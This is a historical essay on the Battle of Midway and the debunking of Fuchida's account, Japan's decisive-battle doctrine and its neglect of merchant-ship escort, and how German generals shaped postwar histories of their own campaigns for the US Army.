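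On 25 May the codebreakers solved Japan's cipher for dates, and Rochefort predicted an attack on Midway on 4 June. Admiral Chester Nimitz, the American commander in the Pacific, made his intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, estimate when and where the carriers would appear. Layton predicted six in the morning, 175 miles from Midway on a bearing of 325 degrees. Nimitz later said this was wrong by five miles, five degrees and five minutes, though Cox thinks that slightly flatters Layton.

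General Delos Emmons, the army commander in Hawaii, urged Nimitz to prepare for what the Japanese could do rather than what they seemed to intend, a precaution the French had neglected in 1940. Nimitz instead planned around their apparent intentions and hid his three carriers north-east of Midway. He was right to take that risk because his evidence came from Japanese orders, whereas the French had guessed at German intentions.

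The codebreakers also helped keep the Japanese from locating the American fleet. Yamamoto had planned for flying boats to refuel from submarines at French Frigate Shoals and then look for the fleet at Pearl Harbor. Nimitz stationed ships at the shoals, and the Japanese cancelled the flight. Meanwhile, an American seaplane tender and a cruiser in the Coral Sea imitated the radio traffic of carriers, and Japanese analysts told Yamamoto that an American carrier force was still there.

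### The morning of 4 June

Carriers were easy to disable and could strike from far beyond the horizon, so each side wanted to find the other first. An American officer quoted in Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* called the problem "one of hitting before we are hit". The times below are local.

1. **0430.** Nagumo launched 108 aircraft against Midway and kept 107 in reserve, armed to attack ships. He sent only a handful of search planes to cover a huge area of sea, and one of them, from the cruiser *Tone*, left half an hour late.
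2. **0603.** An American flying boat reported two Japanese carriers, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (2012). The other two were still unaccounted for.
3. **0700.** Rear Admiral Raymond Spruance began launching aircraft from *Enterprise* and *Hornet*, close to their maximum range. Bombers from Midway started a series of attacks on Nagumo, all of which missed.
4. **0715.** Midway's defenders had hit almost half of the Japanese attackers. Nagumo decided to bomb the island again and ordered his crews to re-arm the reserve for land targets, although Yamamoto had told him to keep it ready for ships.
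5. **0740–0800.** Nagumo learned that *Tone*'s plane had found American ships, and he stopped the re-arming. Historians dispute exactly when the message reached him. The pilot did not mention a carrier until about 0820.
6. **0837–0900.** The aircraft returning from Midway landed. Nagumo then turned north-east towards the Americans.
7. **From about 0920.** Three squadrons of American torpedo bombers attacked one after another, mostly without fighter protection. Only six of the 41 aircraft got back to their carriers, and none scored a hit.
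8. **0955.** Wade McClusky, leading 33 dive-bombers from *Enterprise*, had missed Nagumo because of the change of course and was running short of fuel. He saw a lone destroyer hurrying north-east, guessed that it was rejoining the carriers, and followed it.
9. **About 1020.** McClusky's aircraft and 17 dive-bombers from *Yorktown* arrived at the same moment from different directions. The Japanese fighters were low down, attacking torpedo bombers. Within about five minutes the Americans had set *Kaga*, *Akagi* and *Soryu* on fire.

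The Americans also made many mistakes. *Hornet*'s dive-bombers never found the enemy. Four of *Yorktown*'s pilots had accidentally dropped their bombs into the sea on the way. Nearly all of McClusky's men dived on *Kaga*, but Lieutenant Richard Best noticed and led two others to *Akagi*. Only one bomb hit *Akagi*, but it exploded among fuelled and armed aircraft in the hangar.

The fourth Japanese carrier, *Hiryu*, struck back twice and crippled *Yorktown*, which a submarine later finished off. Late in the afternoon American dive-bombers set *Hiryu* on fire as well. Cox's two accounts give these losses:

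| | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 4 | 1 |
| Other warships sunk | 1 heavy cruiser | 1 destroyer |
| Carrier aircraft | all 248 | 70 in the morning strikes alone |
| Deaths | over 3,000 | 307 |
| Airmen among the dead | 110 | well over 150 |

Most of the Japanese airmen who had attacked Pearl Harbor survived Midway and died later in 1942 around Guadalcanal and the Solomons, where Japan lost more than 1,000 aircraft. The common belief that Midway destroyed Japan's trained aircrew is therefore wrong. Japan found it harder to replace the carriers it lost in the battle and the more than 700 aircraft mechanics who died on them.

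### The miracle and *Shattered Sword*

For decades most American accounts followed Fuchida, who had been aboard *Akagi* but too ill to fly. He claimed that the Japanese carriers' decks were full of aircraft and that they needed only five more minutes to launch a crushing attack. Wargamespace's *Divebombers Mr Rico Zillions of Em* (2014) summarises his other main claim, that the late search plane had cost Nagumo the chance to strike first. In this account, half an hour's delay and a few minutes of bad luck decided the battle.

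Parshall and Tully's *Shattered Sword* (2005) overturned this story. They had already published the main argument with David Dickson in *Doctrine Matters* (2001), which calculated how long the Japanese needed to launch aircraft. Japanese carriers had closed hangars, so crews had to warm up engines on deck to avoid filling the hangars with exhaust. Lifting 21 aircraft to the deck took about 21 minutes, positioning them took another five, and warming the engines took at least fifteen. Preparation therefore took about 40 minutes and take-off another five to ten, and no other aircraft could land during that time.

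According to its log, *Akagi* was landing fighters at 1010, so it could not have had its attack in the air before about 1100. The bombs fell at 1025. American photographs taken soon after 0800 show no attack aircraft on the decks of three of the carriers, and Best remembered seeing only six or seven fighters on *Akagi*. Japan's official history had stated in 1971 that the attack aircraft were still in the hangars, but few Western historians could read it. *Hiryu*, which had not yet been bombed, did not launch its strike until some time between 1040 and 1057.

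The legal scholar Dallas Isom, who interviewed Japanese survivors, argued that re-arming Nagumo's aircraft caused the fatal delay. Parshall and colleagues reply that the lack of a free flight deck held Nagumo back more than the lack of torpedoes. The American attacks kept coming, and his fighters had to land often to reload because each carried only 60 rounds for each of its two cannon. The American torpedo bombers suffered heavy losses and hit nothing, but their attacks helped keep the decks busy.

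Historians now distrust Fuchida for other reasons too. Parshall (2010), in *Reflecting on Fuchida, or “A Tale of Three Whoppers”*, attacked his general honesty, including his claim to have demanded another strike on Pearl Harbor. Bennett (2013), in *Research & Debate*, replied that Parshall was biased and had set out to "bury Fuchida", and Polmar (2017), in *Commentary*, sided with Bennett. Whoever is right about Fuchida's honesty, the ship's log and the photographs are enough to reject the five-minute story. He also had a motive for telling it, since a defeat caused by five minutes of bad luck reflected less badly on the carrier force than one caused by the way it operated.

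Luck still had much to do with the Americans hitting three carriers in five minutes. Cox (2017), in *The Victory—Barely*, calls the simultaneous arrival of the dive-bombers "a total fluke", and thinks an undamaged *Akagi* could have launched an attack capable of sinking all three American carriers. Wildenberg (2005), in *Midway*, gives more credit to better American doctrine. Levy (2014), in *Was There Something Unique to the Japanese That Lost Them the Battle*, warns that such explanations are easy to construct once the result is known. The codebreakers and Nimitz deserve credit for the ambush, and Spruance for attacking early with almost everything he had. The ambush and the early attack gave the Americans a good chance of doing serious damage.

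### Whether a Japanese victory would have changed the war

The table shows how many fleet carriers each side would have had if Nagumo had sunk all three American carriers and lost none of his own. The figures are based on the dates when ships actually entered service, with no further losses.

| | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| After the battle, June 1942 | 3 | 7 |
| End of 1942 | 4 | 8 |
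| End of 1943 | 10 | 8 |
| End of 1944 | 17 | 13 |

The count overstates Japan's strength. One of the Japanese carriers of 1944, the *Shinano*, was a battleship that the navy converted only because of the losses at Midway. The count also leaves out the nine light carriers that the Americans commissioned in 1943. Only one of Japan's new fleet carriers reached a major battle, and an American submarine sank it there. Japan would also have had far fewer aircraft. In 1944, according to the Strategic Studies Institute, the United States built 37,500 combat aircraft and Japan built 8,300.

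A complete victory would thus have given Japan the lead in carriers until late 1943. Yamamoto's planners had expected to put the American fleet out of action for at least a year. How Japan could have used that time is less clear. Its landing force of about 5,800 men expected some 750 marines on Midway but would have met several times as many defenders. Even if the landing had succeeded, Japan would have had to supply the island within range of bombers from Hawaii, as the Naval General Staff had warned.

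The fighting around Guadalcanal is a rough test of how a shortage of carriers would have affected the Americans if they had lost at Midway. At the end of October 1942 they had only one carrier fit for action in the Pacific, the damaged *Enterprise*, but they held the island and Japan withdrew a few months later. The comparison is imperfect because the Americans had an airfield on Guadalcanal and Japan's carrier force was much weaker than it would have been after a victory at Midway.

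Cox makes the best case that Midway mattered. He argues that if the United States had lost the battle, Roosevelt would have struggled to keep to his policy of beating Germany first, and the war in Europe might have gone differently. But abandoning that policy would have sent more American ships and troops to the Pacific, which would hardly have helped Japan. To profit from the delay, Japan would still have needed the United States to accept a compromise peace.

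## Japan's plan for one decisive sea battle and the loss of its merchant fleet

Yamamoto sought at Midway the battle that Japanese naval officers had studied for a generation, a single engagement that would destroy the American fleet and decide the war. The navy had designed its ships and trained its crews for such a battle, but it had done much less to protect the merchant ships that would have to bring home the oil Japan had gone to war for.

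### Tsushima and Mahan

In May 1905 a Russian fleet that had sailed 18,000 miles from the Baltic met Admiral Heihachiro Togo's fleet in the Tsushima Strait, between Japan and Korea. The Japanese sank 21 Russian ships and captured six, according to *Ghosts of Tsushima or Kobayashi Maru* (Major, 2022). Russia made peace that September.

The victory at Tsushima seemed to confirm the theories of Alfred Thayer Mahan, an American naval officer and historian who taught that a navy's first task was to destroy the enemy's main fleet. Bose (2020), in *Influence of Alfred Thayer Mahan*, finds that Mahan influenced Japan's leading naval thinkers, including Saneyuki Akiyama, who had helped Togo plan the battle. In 1935 the navy minister, Mineo Osumi, still answered doubters by pointing out that American strategists revered Mahan too.

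Tsushima was weak evidence for a general rule that one decisive battle could win a war. The Russians had to come to Admiral Togo, their crews were worn out, and their government was facing a revolution at home. None of this would apply to the United States.

### The plan to wear down a larger fleet

The Washington naval treaty of 1922 limited Japan's battleships to 60 per cent of the American tonnage. Japanese officers had wanted 70 per cent, because they believed that an attacking fleet needed to be at least one and a half times as strong as the defender. Against a Japanese fleet of 70 per cent the Americans would have a ratio of 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43, which was too little. At 60 per cent they would have 1.67. The planners meant to make up the difference by weakening the American fleet on its way across the Pacific:

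1. Japan would seize the Philippines, and the American fleet would sail west to recover them.
2. Submarines would find the fleet near Hawaii, follow it and attack it repeatedly.
3. Aircraft based on Japan's islands in the central Pacific would bomb it.
4. Cruisers and destroyers would attack it at night with torpedoes.
5. The battleships would finish it off the next day.

The Americans expected much the same war. HistClo's *World War II Pacific naval campaigns* notes that the planners of War Plan Orange also assumed Japan would take the Philippines and the main American fleet would then sail west. A weakness of the Japanese plan was that the Americans could choose when to sail and could wait until they had built a bigger fleet.

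The navy also had evidence from its own exercises that the plan might fail. In January 1941 Yamamoto told the navy minister that war games of the decisive battle had never produced a convincing victory. The umpires usually stopped the games when the Japanese seemed likely to lose their ships gradually.

### Torpedoes and battleships before escorts

The plan produced some excellent weapons. The Type 93 torpedo burned its fuel in pure oxygen, so it left almost no wake and could run about 20 kilometres at nearly 50 knots. The standard American destroyer torpedo ran about 5.5 kilometres at a slightly lower speed. Japanese crews trained hard for night fighting and had superb binoculars. Off Savo Island, near Guadalcanal, they sank four Allied heavy cruisers in one night in August 1942 without losing a ship. But they withdrew without attacking the transports supplying the American landing, and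 on the way home an old American submarine sank one of their cruisers.

The navy also built the world's two largest battleships, *Yamato* and *Musashi*, with 18-inch guns meant to outrange any American ship. Neither fought an American battleship, and aircraft sank both.

The Japanese navy gave escorts its lowest priority. Its standard escort, the *kaibokan* or coast defence ship, was originally a vessel for protecting fishing boats in the Kuril Islands. Until the autumn of 1943 each carried only twelve depth charges, the underwater bombs that ships drop on submarines. One subsection of the Naval General Staff handled escort for the whole empire, and nobody more senior argued for escorts. This account comes from Sturma's *Convoy HI-72*, which draws on Mark Parillo's history of the merchant marine and the writings of Atsushi Oi, a Japanese escort officer.

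Japanese scientists had worked on anti-submarine technology, including sonar, radar for escorts and advanced depth charges, according to *Japanese Anti-Submarine Warfare and Weapons*, which presents the findings of a postwar American technical mission to Japan. The mission was struck by the "enormous gulf" between these ideas and what the navy achieved.

Japan had also seen what submarines could do when it worked closely with the Royal Navy in the First World War, in which German submarines came near to defeating Britain. But according to Weapons and Warfare's *Imperial Japanese Navy Antisubmarine Escorts 1941-45*, the gun battle at Jutland in 1916 made a greater impression on Japanese admirals. The Diplomat's *Did a Failure to Plan for Anti-Submarine Warfare Doom the Imperial Japanese* (2019) reports Phillip Ramirez's argument that relations between civilians and the military explain why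 Britain adapted and Japan did not. This is plausible, since no Japanese civilian could overrule the navy, and the people who depended on merchant ships had little say in how the navy protected those ships.

### The shipping account

Japan began the war with about 6 million gross tons of ocean-going merchant ships (a gross ton measures a ship's internal volume). The army had taken 2.2 million tons and the navy 1.9 million, which left 1.9 million for the economy. In October 1941 the head of the Planning Board had said the economy needed 3 million, as Okazaki reports in *Planning Mass Production of Merchant Ships in Japan during the Pacific War*. The government expected the army and navy to return most of their ships after the opening conquests. The army returned about 720,000 tons in 1942, but the fighting around Guadalcanal then forced both services to take ships back.

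The table's figures for ships built and sunk come from *The Effects of the World War II Submarine Campaigns* (Pearsall, 1994). The tonnage afloat is a running total, which also adds in 1942 the 823,000 tons that Japan captured, mostly early in the war.

| | Built (million tons) | Sunk (million tons) | Afloat at the end (million tons) | New ships as a share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 6.1 | 27% |
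| 1943 | 0.77 | 1.80 | 5.1 | 43% |
| 1944 | 1.70 | 3.83 | 3.0 | 44% |
| January–June 1945 | 0.50 | 1.61 | 1.9 | 31% |

The total fits the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's count. *The War Against Japanese Transportation 1941-1945* (1947) reports that American investigators found 1.8 million tons afloat at the surrender, of which only 650,000 tons was in working order in the waters around Japan. The investigators had to compare about fifty incomplete Japanese lists, so the yearly figures are approximate.

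Submarines sank 4.9 million of the 8.3 million tons of merchant shipping that Japan lost, or 59 per cent. Their share was 78 per cent in the year to October 1943 and 74 per cent from then until August 1944. It fell to 34 per cent in the last year of the war, when aircraft and mines caused most of the losses. Carrier aircraft had already sunk 186,000 tons in two days in February 1944 at Truk, a Japanese base in the central Pacific.

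Japan also wasted much of the shipping it had. The army, the navy and the civilian authorities ran separate fleets, so an empty army ship returning from the south might pass an empty civilian ship going there to load. Imports of sixteen major bulk goods fell from 20 million tonnes in 1941 to 10 million in 1944 and 2.7 million in the first half of 1945.

Oil imports peaked in August 1943, declined unevenly and stopped in April 1945. Tanker losses only partly explain this, because Japan built new tankers and converted cargo ships, which raised its merchant tanker fleet from 575,000 tons at the start of the war to about 860,000 at the end of 1944. But each voyage took longer as convoys formed up and took detours, and American forces were closing the routes. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey criticises the Americans for not ordering submarines to hunt tankers specifically until 1944. It argues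 that an earlier order could have caused an acute fuel shortage in Japan by the end of 1943, a year before one occurred.

### Faulty torpedoes and a false reassurance

Before the war the Americans had not planned a campaign against merchant shipping either. They had expected their submarines to support the battle fleet, and treaties forbade submarines to sink merchant ships without warning. The Americans dropped this restriction within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

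The American submarine campaign began badly. Torpedoes ran too deep, and their detonators often failed. In July 1943 the submarine *Tinosa* fired fifteen at a huge Japanese tanker, and most of them hit it without exploding. The US Navy did not correct the last of the main faults until that autumn. Many captains were also too cautious. According to HistoryNet, American submarines sank about 180 merchant ships in some 350 patrols in 1942.

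This made Japan's defences look better than they were. Its planners had expected to lose 800,000 tons of shipping in the first year and less after that, once they had the situation under control. Actual losses in the first year were close to a million tons, which was not alarmingly above the forecast. The Americans then repaired their torpedoes and sent out more submarines. By Sturma's figures, the number on patrol in the Pacific rose from 47 in February 1943 to 104 in May 1944.

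### Late convoys and the Grand Escort Command

Convoys make merchant ships harder to find, because a group is hardly easier to spot in an empty ocean than a single ship, and they allow a few escorts to protect many ships. But they also cause delays, since ships must wait for one another and sail at the speed of the slowest. Japan was short of ships from the first day of the war, so these delays were a serious drawback, and convoys may not have seemed worthwhile while losses were moderate. The navy began regular convoys only in 1943, and then only on the Singapore route. Until about March 1944 it had some 25 ships regularly assigned to ocean escort, many of them worn out. Some merchant captains mounted wooden guns to make their ships look armed.

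On 15 November 1943 the navy set up the Grand Escort Command, its first headquarters devoted to defending shipping. Within months regular convoys were running to Manila, Saigon, Borneo and Formosa (Taiwan). By the end of 1944 the command had more than 150 escorts, and its air strength had also grown. In *Interrogation Nav No. 74*, a Japanese officer told American interrogators that the navy had at first considered anti-submarine flying unimportant and had expanded it quickly only from December 1943.

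But the command could not order the Combined Fleet, the navy's main fighting force, to hand over destroyers, and the fleet never released as many as the command requested. The command assembled escorts for each voyage as they became available, so their crews had rarely trained together. Japanese radar was poor. Escorts could not measure how deep a submarine was and tended to set their depth charges to explode above it. From early 1943 the Americans were also reading the code that gave the routes and timetables of Japanese shipping, so they often knew where a convoy would be.

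The convoy that Sturma studied shows how these weaknesses combined. HI-72 left Singapore on 6 September 1944 and grew to nine transports and five escorts as more ships joined. Three American submarines were waiting for it. Early on 12 September they sank the frigate *Hirado*, which carried the escort commander, and by the end of the day they had sunk six ships. One of the submarines, *Pampanito*, had found its target by radar from fifteen miles away. Another, *Sealion*, dived below 500 feet and survived 31 depth charges. Aircraft and a fourth submarine attacked the remaining ships, and only one transport reached Japan undamaged. The convoy lost some 12,000 tons of oil and about as much bauxite, and 1,453 Allied prisoners of war died.

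Reports from two of the transports recommended permanent escort groups with regular commanders and joint training. Neither report mentioned that the Americans might be reading Japanese codes. Convoy defence was still improving, and the Americans lost nineteen submarines in 1944, more than in any other year of the war. By then convoys were keeping to shallow coastal waters by day, and a voyage from Singapore to Japan that had once taken less than ten days could take 24. At that pace, even a ship that was never attacked delivered less than half as much cargo over the same period.

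### The Atlantic comparison

The British and Americans made some of the same mistakes as Japan but corrected them much sooner. In September 1939 Britain sent the aircraft carrier *Courageous* to hunt submarines, a use Winston Churchill favoured over escorting convoys. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Escort of Convoy* describes how a German submarine sank it within weeks of the outbreak of war. In early 1942 the Americans left ships unescorted off their own coast and lost a great many.

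*Der Seekrieg 1939 bis 1945* ("The War at Sea"), from the German armed forces' centre for military history (ZMSBw), gives yearly totals for Allied shipping. The Allies lost 8.2 million tons in 1942 and built 7.2 million. In 1943 they lost 3.6 million and built 14.6 million. Most of the change came from American shipyards, but better protection also helped to cut losses by 56 per cent.

To keep its merchant fleet from shrinking, Japan would have had to prevent 57 per cent of its losses in 1943 and 56 per cent in 1944, almost exactly the improvement that the Allies achieved. This rough comparison suggests that good escorts, used as in the Atlantic, might just have been enough. But the Allies' success also depended on radar, long-range aircraft and codebreaking, and Japan was well behind in radar and had no comparable codebreaking success.

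### Could Japan have built both fleets?

Defenders of the navy can argue that Japan lacked the industry for both a battle fleet and a large escort force. If it had spent its steel on escorts, the American fleet would have arrived sooner and met less resistance, and escorts could not have stopped aircraft carriers. Warships and merchant ships did compete for the same yards and steel. According to Okazaki's figures, merchant shipbuilding fell from 428,000 tons in 1937 to 241,000 in 1941 while the navy prepared for war.

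But Japan was able to build far more merchant ships once it tried. The navy took over merchant shipbuilding in 1942 and gave each yard one or two simple designs, and the yards welded ships together from large sections. At Mitsubishi's Nagasaki yard, building times fell by more than half. In 1944 Japan's yards built 1.73 million tons, seven times as much as in 1941, though many of the new ships were flimsy and merchant shipbuilding used about a third of the country's steel in 1944. Japan also completed 169 *kaibokan* (escort ships) by the end of the war, most of them after steel had become scarcer, so it could have built at least some of them earlier.

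The two giant battleships displaced about 64,000 tons each, and a typical *kaibokan* escort about 900, so the pair weighed as much as 140 escorts. Weight is a crude measure, since escorts also needed engines, sonar and trained crews, but 140 would have been more than five times the number that Japan regularly used for ocean escort before March 1944. Japan might also have built escorts in place of some submarines. *Japanese Naval Shipbuilding*, a wartime American estimate, lists 114 new Japanese submarines from 1941 to 1944, twice the number of new destroyers. Japan used its submarines mainly against warships instead of supply ships.

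The defence is more convincing about the outcome of the war than about the navy's choices. More escorts in 1942 and 1943 would probably have kept oil and ore coming for longer. They would have done little against the carriers and land-based aircraft of late 1944, or against the mines that American bombers began dropping around Japan in March 1945. Those mines sank or disabled 670,000 tons of shipping.

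### The battles of 1944

The navy finally fought the great battle it had planned for in June 1944, when the Americans invaded the Mariana Islands. In the Battle of the Philippine Sea, it lost three carriers and most of its carrier aircraft. American submarines sank two of the carriers, *Taiho* and *Shokaku*, so the navy's neglect of anti-submarine warfare had weakened the battle fleet as well as the merchant fleet.

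The Japanese navy sought a decisive battle again at Leyte Gulf in the Philippines in October 1944 and, by Major's count, lost four carriers, three battleships, nine cruisers and ten destroyers. By then the shortage of tankers and fuel had split the fleet. The battleships were based near Singapore, close to the oil wells, while the carriers were in Japan, where the navy was trying to train new pilots.

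Major attributes this persistence to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when evidence contradicts their beliefs. He compares the admirals to members of a cult whose faith survived a failed prophecy because they supported one another. The comparison fits the abandoned war games better than it fits Leyte. Admiral Soemu Toyoda, who commanded the Combined Fleet in 1944, said after the war that losing the Philippines would have cut the fleet off from its oil, so there was no point in saving the ships by giving up the islands.

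## How German generals shaped the record of their own skill

After 1945 more than 700 German officers wrote histories of their own campaigns for the US Army, and several of the best-known generals also published memoirs. They were judging their own work, and some faced prosecution for war crimes, so their claims about German skill need checking against wartime documents. Even one officer's account can mislead for decades, as Mitsuo Fuchida's story about Midway did with American readers.

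### Halder and the Historical Division

In July 1945 the US Army sent a small commission to Europe to question captured German commanders. Howell (2016), in *Von den Besiegten lernen?* ("Learning from the Defeated?"), traces the programme that grew out of it. The Army's Historical Division wanted German accounts of the war for its official history. From 1946 it gathered prisoners in camps in Hesse and Bavaria and had them write studies, and after their release it paid them to continue at home. In 1948 it put Franz Halder, the former chief of the General Staff, in charge of the Control Group, a small office of German officers that supervised the work. He stayed until the programme ended in 1961. Howell counts more than 2,500 studies, while Shaughnessy, in a history of the US Air Force's smaller project, gives about 2,000.

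The Americans chose the subjects. Halder's office drew up the outlines, picked the authors and corrected the drafts, and Halder made the final decisions on all of it, including the fees. A member of the office said he appointed only former General Staff officers who were "of like mind", because outsiders might have harmed the cause. In 1953 he asked another general to consult him before recruiting anyone, since some old colleagues had gone their own way.

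German officers had controlled the drafts even before that. The Historical Division was losing staff to demobilisation, so from 1946 it let panels of senior prisoners review each manuscript before passing it on. At Garmisch, where the prisoners wrote about the eastern front, a second German committee also checked every study. In March 1947, Field Marshal Georg von Küchler told the writers there to describe German deeds from the German standpoint, praise the troops, criticise nobody and incriminate no comrade.

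Around May 1945 the Americans secretly recorded a conversation between Heinz Guderian and two other captured generals, who feared that the army's leaders would become a laughing stock. The three agreed to tell the Americans that one sick brain had caused the catastrophe. One of them, Field Marshal Wilhelm von Leeb, wanted everyone to stress that the German officer "has done nothing but his duty in this war".

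So agreement among hundreds of these studies is much weaker evidence than agreement among hundreds of independent witnesses would be. In its 1954 guide to the collection, the U.S. Army Historical Division admitted that the early authors had relied largely on memory. Another German general, Anton von Bechtolsheim, rated the usefulness of each study for the guide.

### Why the Americans wanted the studies

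Until 1948 American planners expected to abandon most of western Europe if the Soviet Union attacked, and to reconquer it later. They then decided to try to hold the Rhine. Their army had spent most of the war attacking and knew little about long defence against a larger enemy, whereas the Germans had spent two years retreating from the Red Army. By August 1948 American staffs and schools had ordered 586 copies of German studies, of which the Historical Division had delivered only 109.

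The division was also short of money and used the studies to justify its own existence, so it had little reason to question its authors closely. Some of its officers sympathised with them. Paul Robinett, who ran the branch that distributed the studies, called the war crimes trials one of the blackest chapters in recent history. Other Americans were more critical, and in November 1953 one complained to the Army's headquarters in Europe about a German guest lecturer who had spoken on the occupation of the Soviet Union without mentioning the mistreatment of prisoners or the extermination of Jews and Slavs.

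When Halder retired, the US government gave him its second-highest award for civilian employees. The New York Times described him in a headline as a German army chief jailed by the Nazis. The Gestapo had imprisoned him late in the war, but he had also planned the invasion of the Soviet Union.

### The memoirs

The public learned the generals' version from books. Basil Liddell Hart, the British military writer, interviewed captured generals and published *The Other Side of the Hill* in 1948. Guderian's memoir appeared in German in 1951 and in English, as *Panzer Leader*, in 1952. Erich von Manstein's *Lost Victories* followed in 1955. Liddell Hart wrote forewords to the English editions of both memoirs and had a stake in their authors' reputations. At his request, Guderian added a paragraph to the English edition only, crediting Liddell Hart with the idea of sending tanks deep behind the enemy's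 front.

The three books differ in detail, but a reader could take the same defence from all of them: that Hitler made the mistakes that mattered, that mud, cold and endless Soviet manpower accounted for the rest of the defeat, and that the army fought a decent war while others committed the crimes.

The Americans held the captured German army files and let Halder's authors use them, but civilian historians could not see them until the late 1950s, so for years few people could check any of this. Megargee also warns that Halder heavily edited his war diary, one of the main sources for 1941, after the war. The entry of 3 July 1941, in which Halder thought the Soviet campaign practically won, is probably safe to use, since he would hardly have invented it to improve his reputation. Entries in which he foresees trouble deserve more suspicion.

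### Hitler's mistakes and the generals' own

Megargee wrote *Inside Hitler's High Command* (2000) to refute the belief that Hitler's folly alone had ruined the most competent staff in the world. According to a review of the book, Megargee shows that Hitler's senior military advisers were as short-sighted about strategy as Hitler himself. They had helped make several of the decisions they later blamed on him.

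Guderian and others, for example, held Hitler entirely responsible for the halt outside Dunkirk in May 1940. But according to an article on HistoryNet, Guderian's own war diary shows that he asked for a halt to rest and refit his tanks. Hitler gave the order and remains responsible for it, but he wasn't overruling a united group of generals who saw the danger.

In the summer of 1940, before Hitler asked for a plan, Halder and the army's commander-in-chief, Walther von Brauchitsch, also began planning an attack on the Soviet Union, partly because a campaign against Britain would have given the leading role to the navy and the air force. The planners' own geographers reported that more than 40 per cent of Soviet arms industry lay in the Urals or beyond. Georg Thomas's economic study implied only a quarter, but either figure meant that the Soviets could go on making weapons after losing Moscow.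 The army gave the railway repair troops, on whom any long advance would depend, the lowest priority of all the units moving east. Gross attributes this to the habits of the General Staff, where specialising in supply damaged an officer's career.

The generals also blamed Hitler for turning south to Kiev in August 1941, although a lack of supplies had already stopped the armies in the centre. Yet in October the high command was still considering an advance of another 1,600 kilometres, through the Caucasus and Iran into Iraq.

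Guderian and Manstein emphasized the freedom that German commanders had until Hitler took it away. Gross finds that the General Staff itself tightened its control over army and division commanders after the first weeks in Russia, before Hitler restricted them further.

On other occasions Hitler did overrule good advice:

- **Autumn 1939.** He wanted to attack in the west in November. The army's leaders asked for time because their troops had performed poorly in Poland. Bad weather forced a delay, and over the winter the army retrained.
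- **El Alamein, November 1942.** Erwin Rommel, beaten by a stronger British army in Egypt, ordered a retreat. Hitler told him to stand fast, which increased the losses.
- **Tunisia, 1942–43.** Rommel wanted to abandon North Africa because the Allies controlled the sea and the air. Hitler sent large reinforcements instead, and the Allies captured them in May 1943.
- **The retreat in the east.** From 1942 Hitler usually refused to let commanders give up ground, although withdrawing and counter-attacking was the best hope for a weaker army.

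The last two cases are less clear-cut than the memoirs suggest. Field Marshal Albert Kesselring, the German commander in the Mediterranean, sided with Hitler over Tunisia. Gross notes that many generals of the Second World War had been junior officers in the First and believed that their seniors had lost that war by giving up too soon at the Marne. Some therefore held hopeless positions out of conviction as well as obedience.

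Hitler's first order to stand fast, in December 1941, probably saved the army in front of Moscow from collapse, according to HistoryNet's article. But its success did harm later, because Hitler remembered it whenever a general asked to withdraw.

### Weather and numbers

The German army had fought in Russia during the First World War, so neither the autumn mud of 1941 nor the cold should have surprised it. At the end of September, and again in mid-November, its supply experts warned that the railways could carry winter equipment or support an attack on Moscow, but not both. The generals chose the attack. In November Halder suggested that it might not snow until mid-January. The generals did not pass the supply experts' warnings on to Hitler. He would very likely have ignored them, but that does not excuse the generals' silence.

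Soviet numbers explain Germany's defeats better in the later years of the war than in 1941. The Red Army was larger than the invading force in 1941, but its men were spread from Poland to the Pacific, so the Germans were probably not outnumbered where they attacked. The Soviets then called up reserves that German planners had hardly considered, so a general who blamed Soviet numbers for that year's failure was partly describing a German planning mistake.

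The studies for the Americans also portrayed the Soviet enemy as a force of nature. General Erhard Raus called Russia's space and climate "weapons". Other authors described Soviet soldiers as frugal, close to nature and hardly troubled by the weather, and thought no westerner could fully understand them. If distance, frost and sheer mass had defeated the Germans, there was little need to ask whether Soviet commanders had planned better.

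### The army and the crimes

Günther Blumentritt, one of Halder's most productive authors, wrote that "genuine soldiers" like himself had never murdered anyone. He and others described officers who kept out of politics and merely obeyed. But in June 1933 the defence minister, General Werner von Blomberg, had declared that the time for being unpolitical was over. Hitler paid his most senior commanders tax-free monthly bonuses, and in 1943 Guderian received an estate in annexed Poland worth over a million Reichsmarks. Howell, drawing partly on the historian Wolfram Wette's *The Wehrmacht*, finds that most generals trusted Hitler, and that those who quarrelled with him usually did so over military questions rather than his policy.

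The documents prove that the army took part in the crimes. Its leaders helped draft the orders for the war in the east, including the one to shoot captured Soviet political officers, and its troops carried them out. Soldiers killed large numbers of civilians in the name of fighting partisans, and the army let millions of prisoners die. Its leaders accepted the SS killing squads before the invasion and then gave them supplies and other help.

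Manstein claimed in *Lost Victories* that he had refused to apply the order to shoot political officers, but his army's reports record such shootings. In November 1941 he signed an order calling for the eradication of the "Jewish-Bolshevik system", and when a prosecutor confronted him with it at Nuremberg, he said he had forgotten it. A British court sentenced him to prison in 1949. Küchler had told the authors at Garmisch to incriminate nobody. An American court sentenced him to twenty years in 1948, but he was free by 1952.

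In a speech he drafted for a visit to Washington in 1955, Halder described incriminating documents as sham orders and deliberately ambiguous instructions that officers had written to blunt Hitler's interference. This argument could be used to dismiss any incriminating document. Officers had also been able to object openly. In Poland in 1939, Colonel General Johannes Blaskowitz complained to Berlin about SS atrocities. Brauchitsch reprimanded him and he never became a field marshal, but he kept serving until the end of the war.

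Leaving out the crimes also made the army look more skilful than it was. The plan to starve Soviet civilians, for instance, was partly a way round a supply problem the army had failed to solve. A study that covered only the campaign's manoeuvres could leave out both the crime and the bad planning behind it.

### From Halder's office to American doctrine

In 1952 the US Army asked Halder to criticise *FM 100-5*, its main manual on operations. He and six other former officers, including Bechtolsheim, spent a year on it. They objected that the manual was an attempt to foresee everything and left too little to the commander on the spot, that it treated defence as a stopgap, and that it neglected tanks. The 1954 edition gave mobile defence equal standing with the defence of fixed positions. In a mobile defence a few troops hold the front while most wait behind it to counter-attack.

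The historian Kevin Soutor considers the German studies the main reason the Americans changed the manual. Howell thinks it plausible that the studies had some influence, but impossible to measure how much. The Americans also had their own reason to change it, because they had too few troops to hold a continuous line across Europe.

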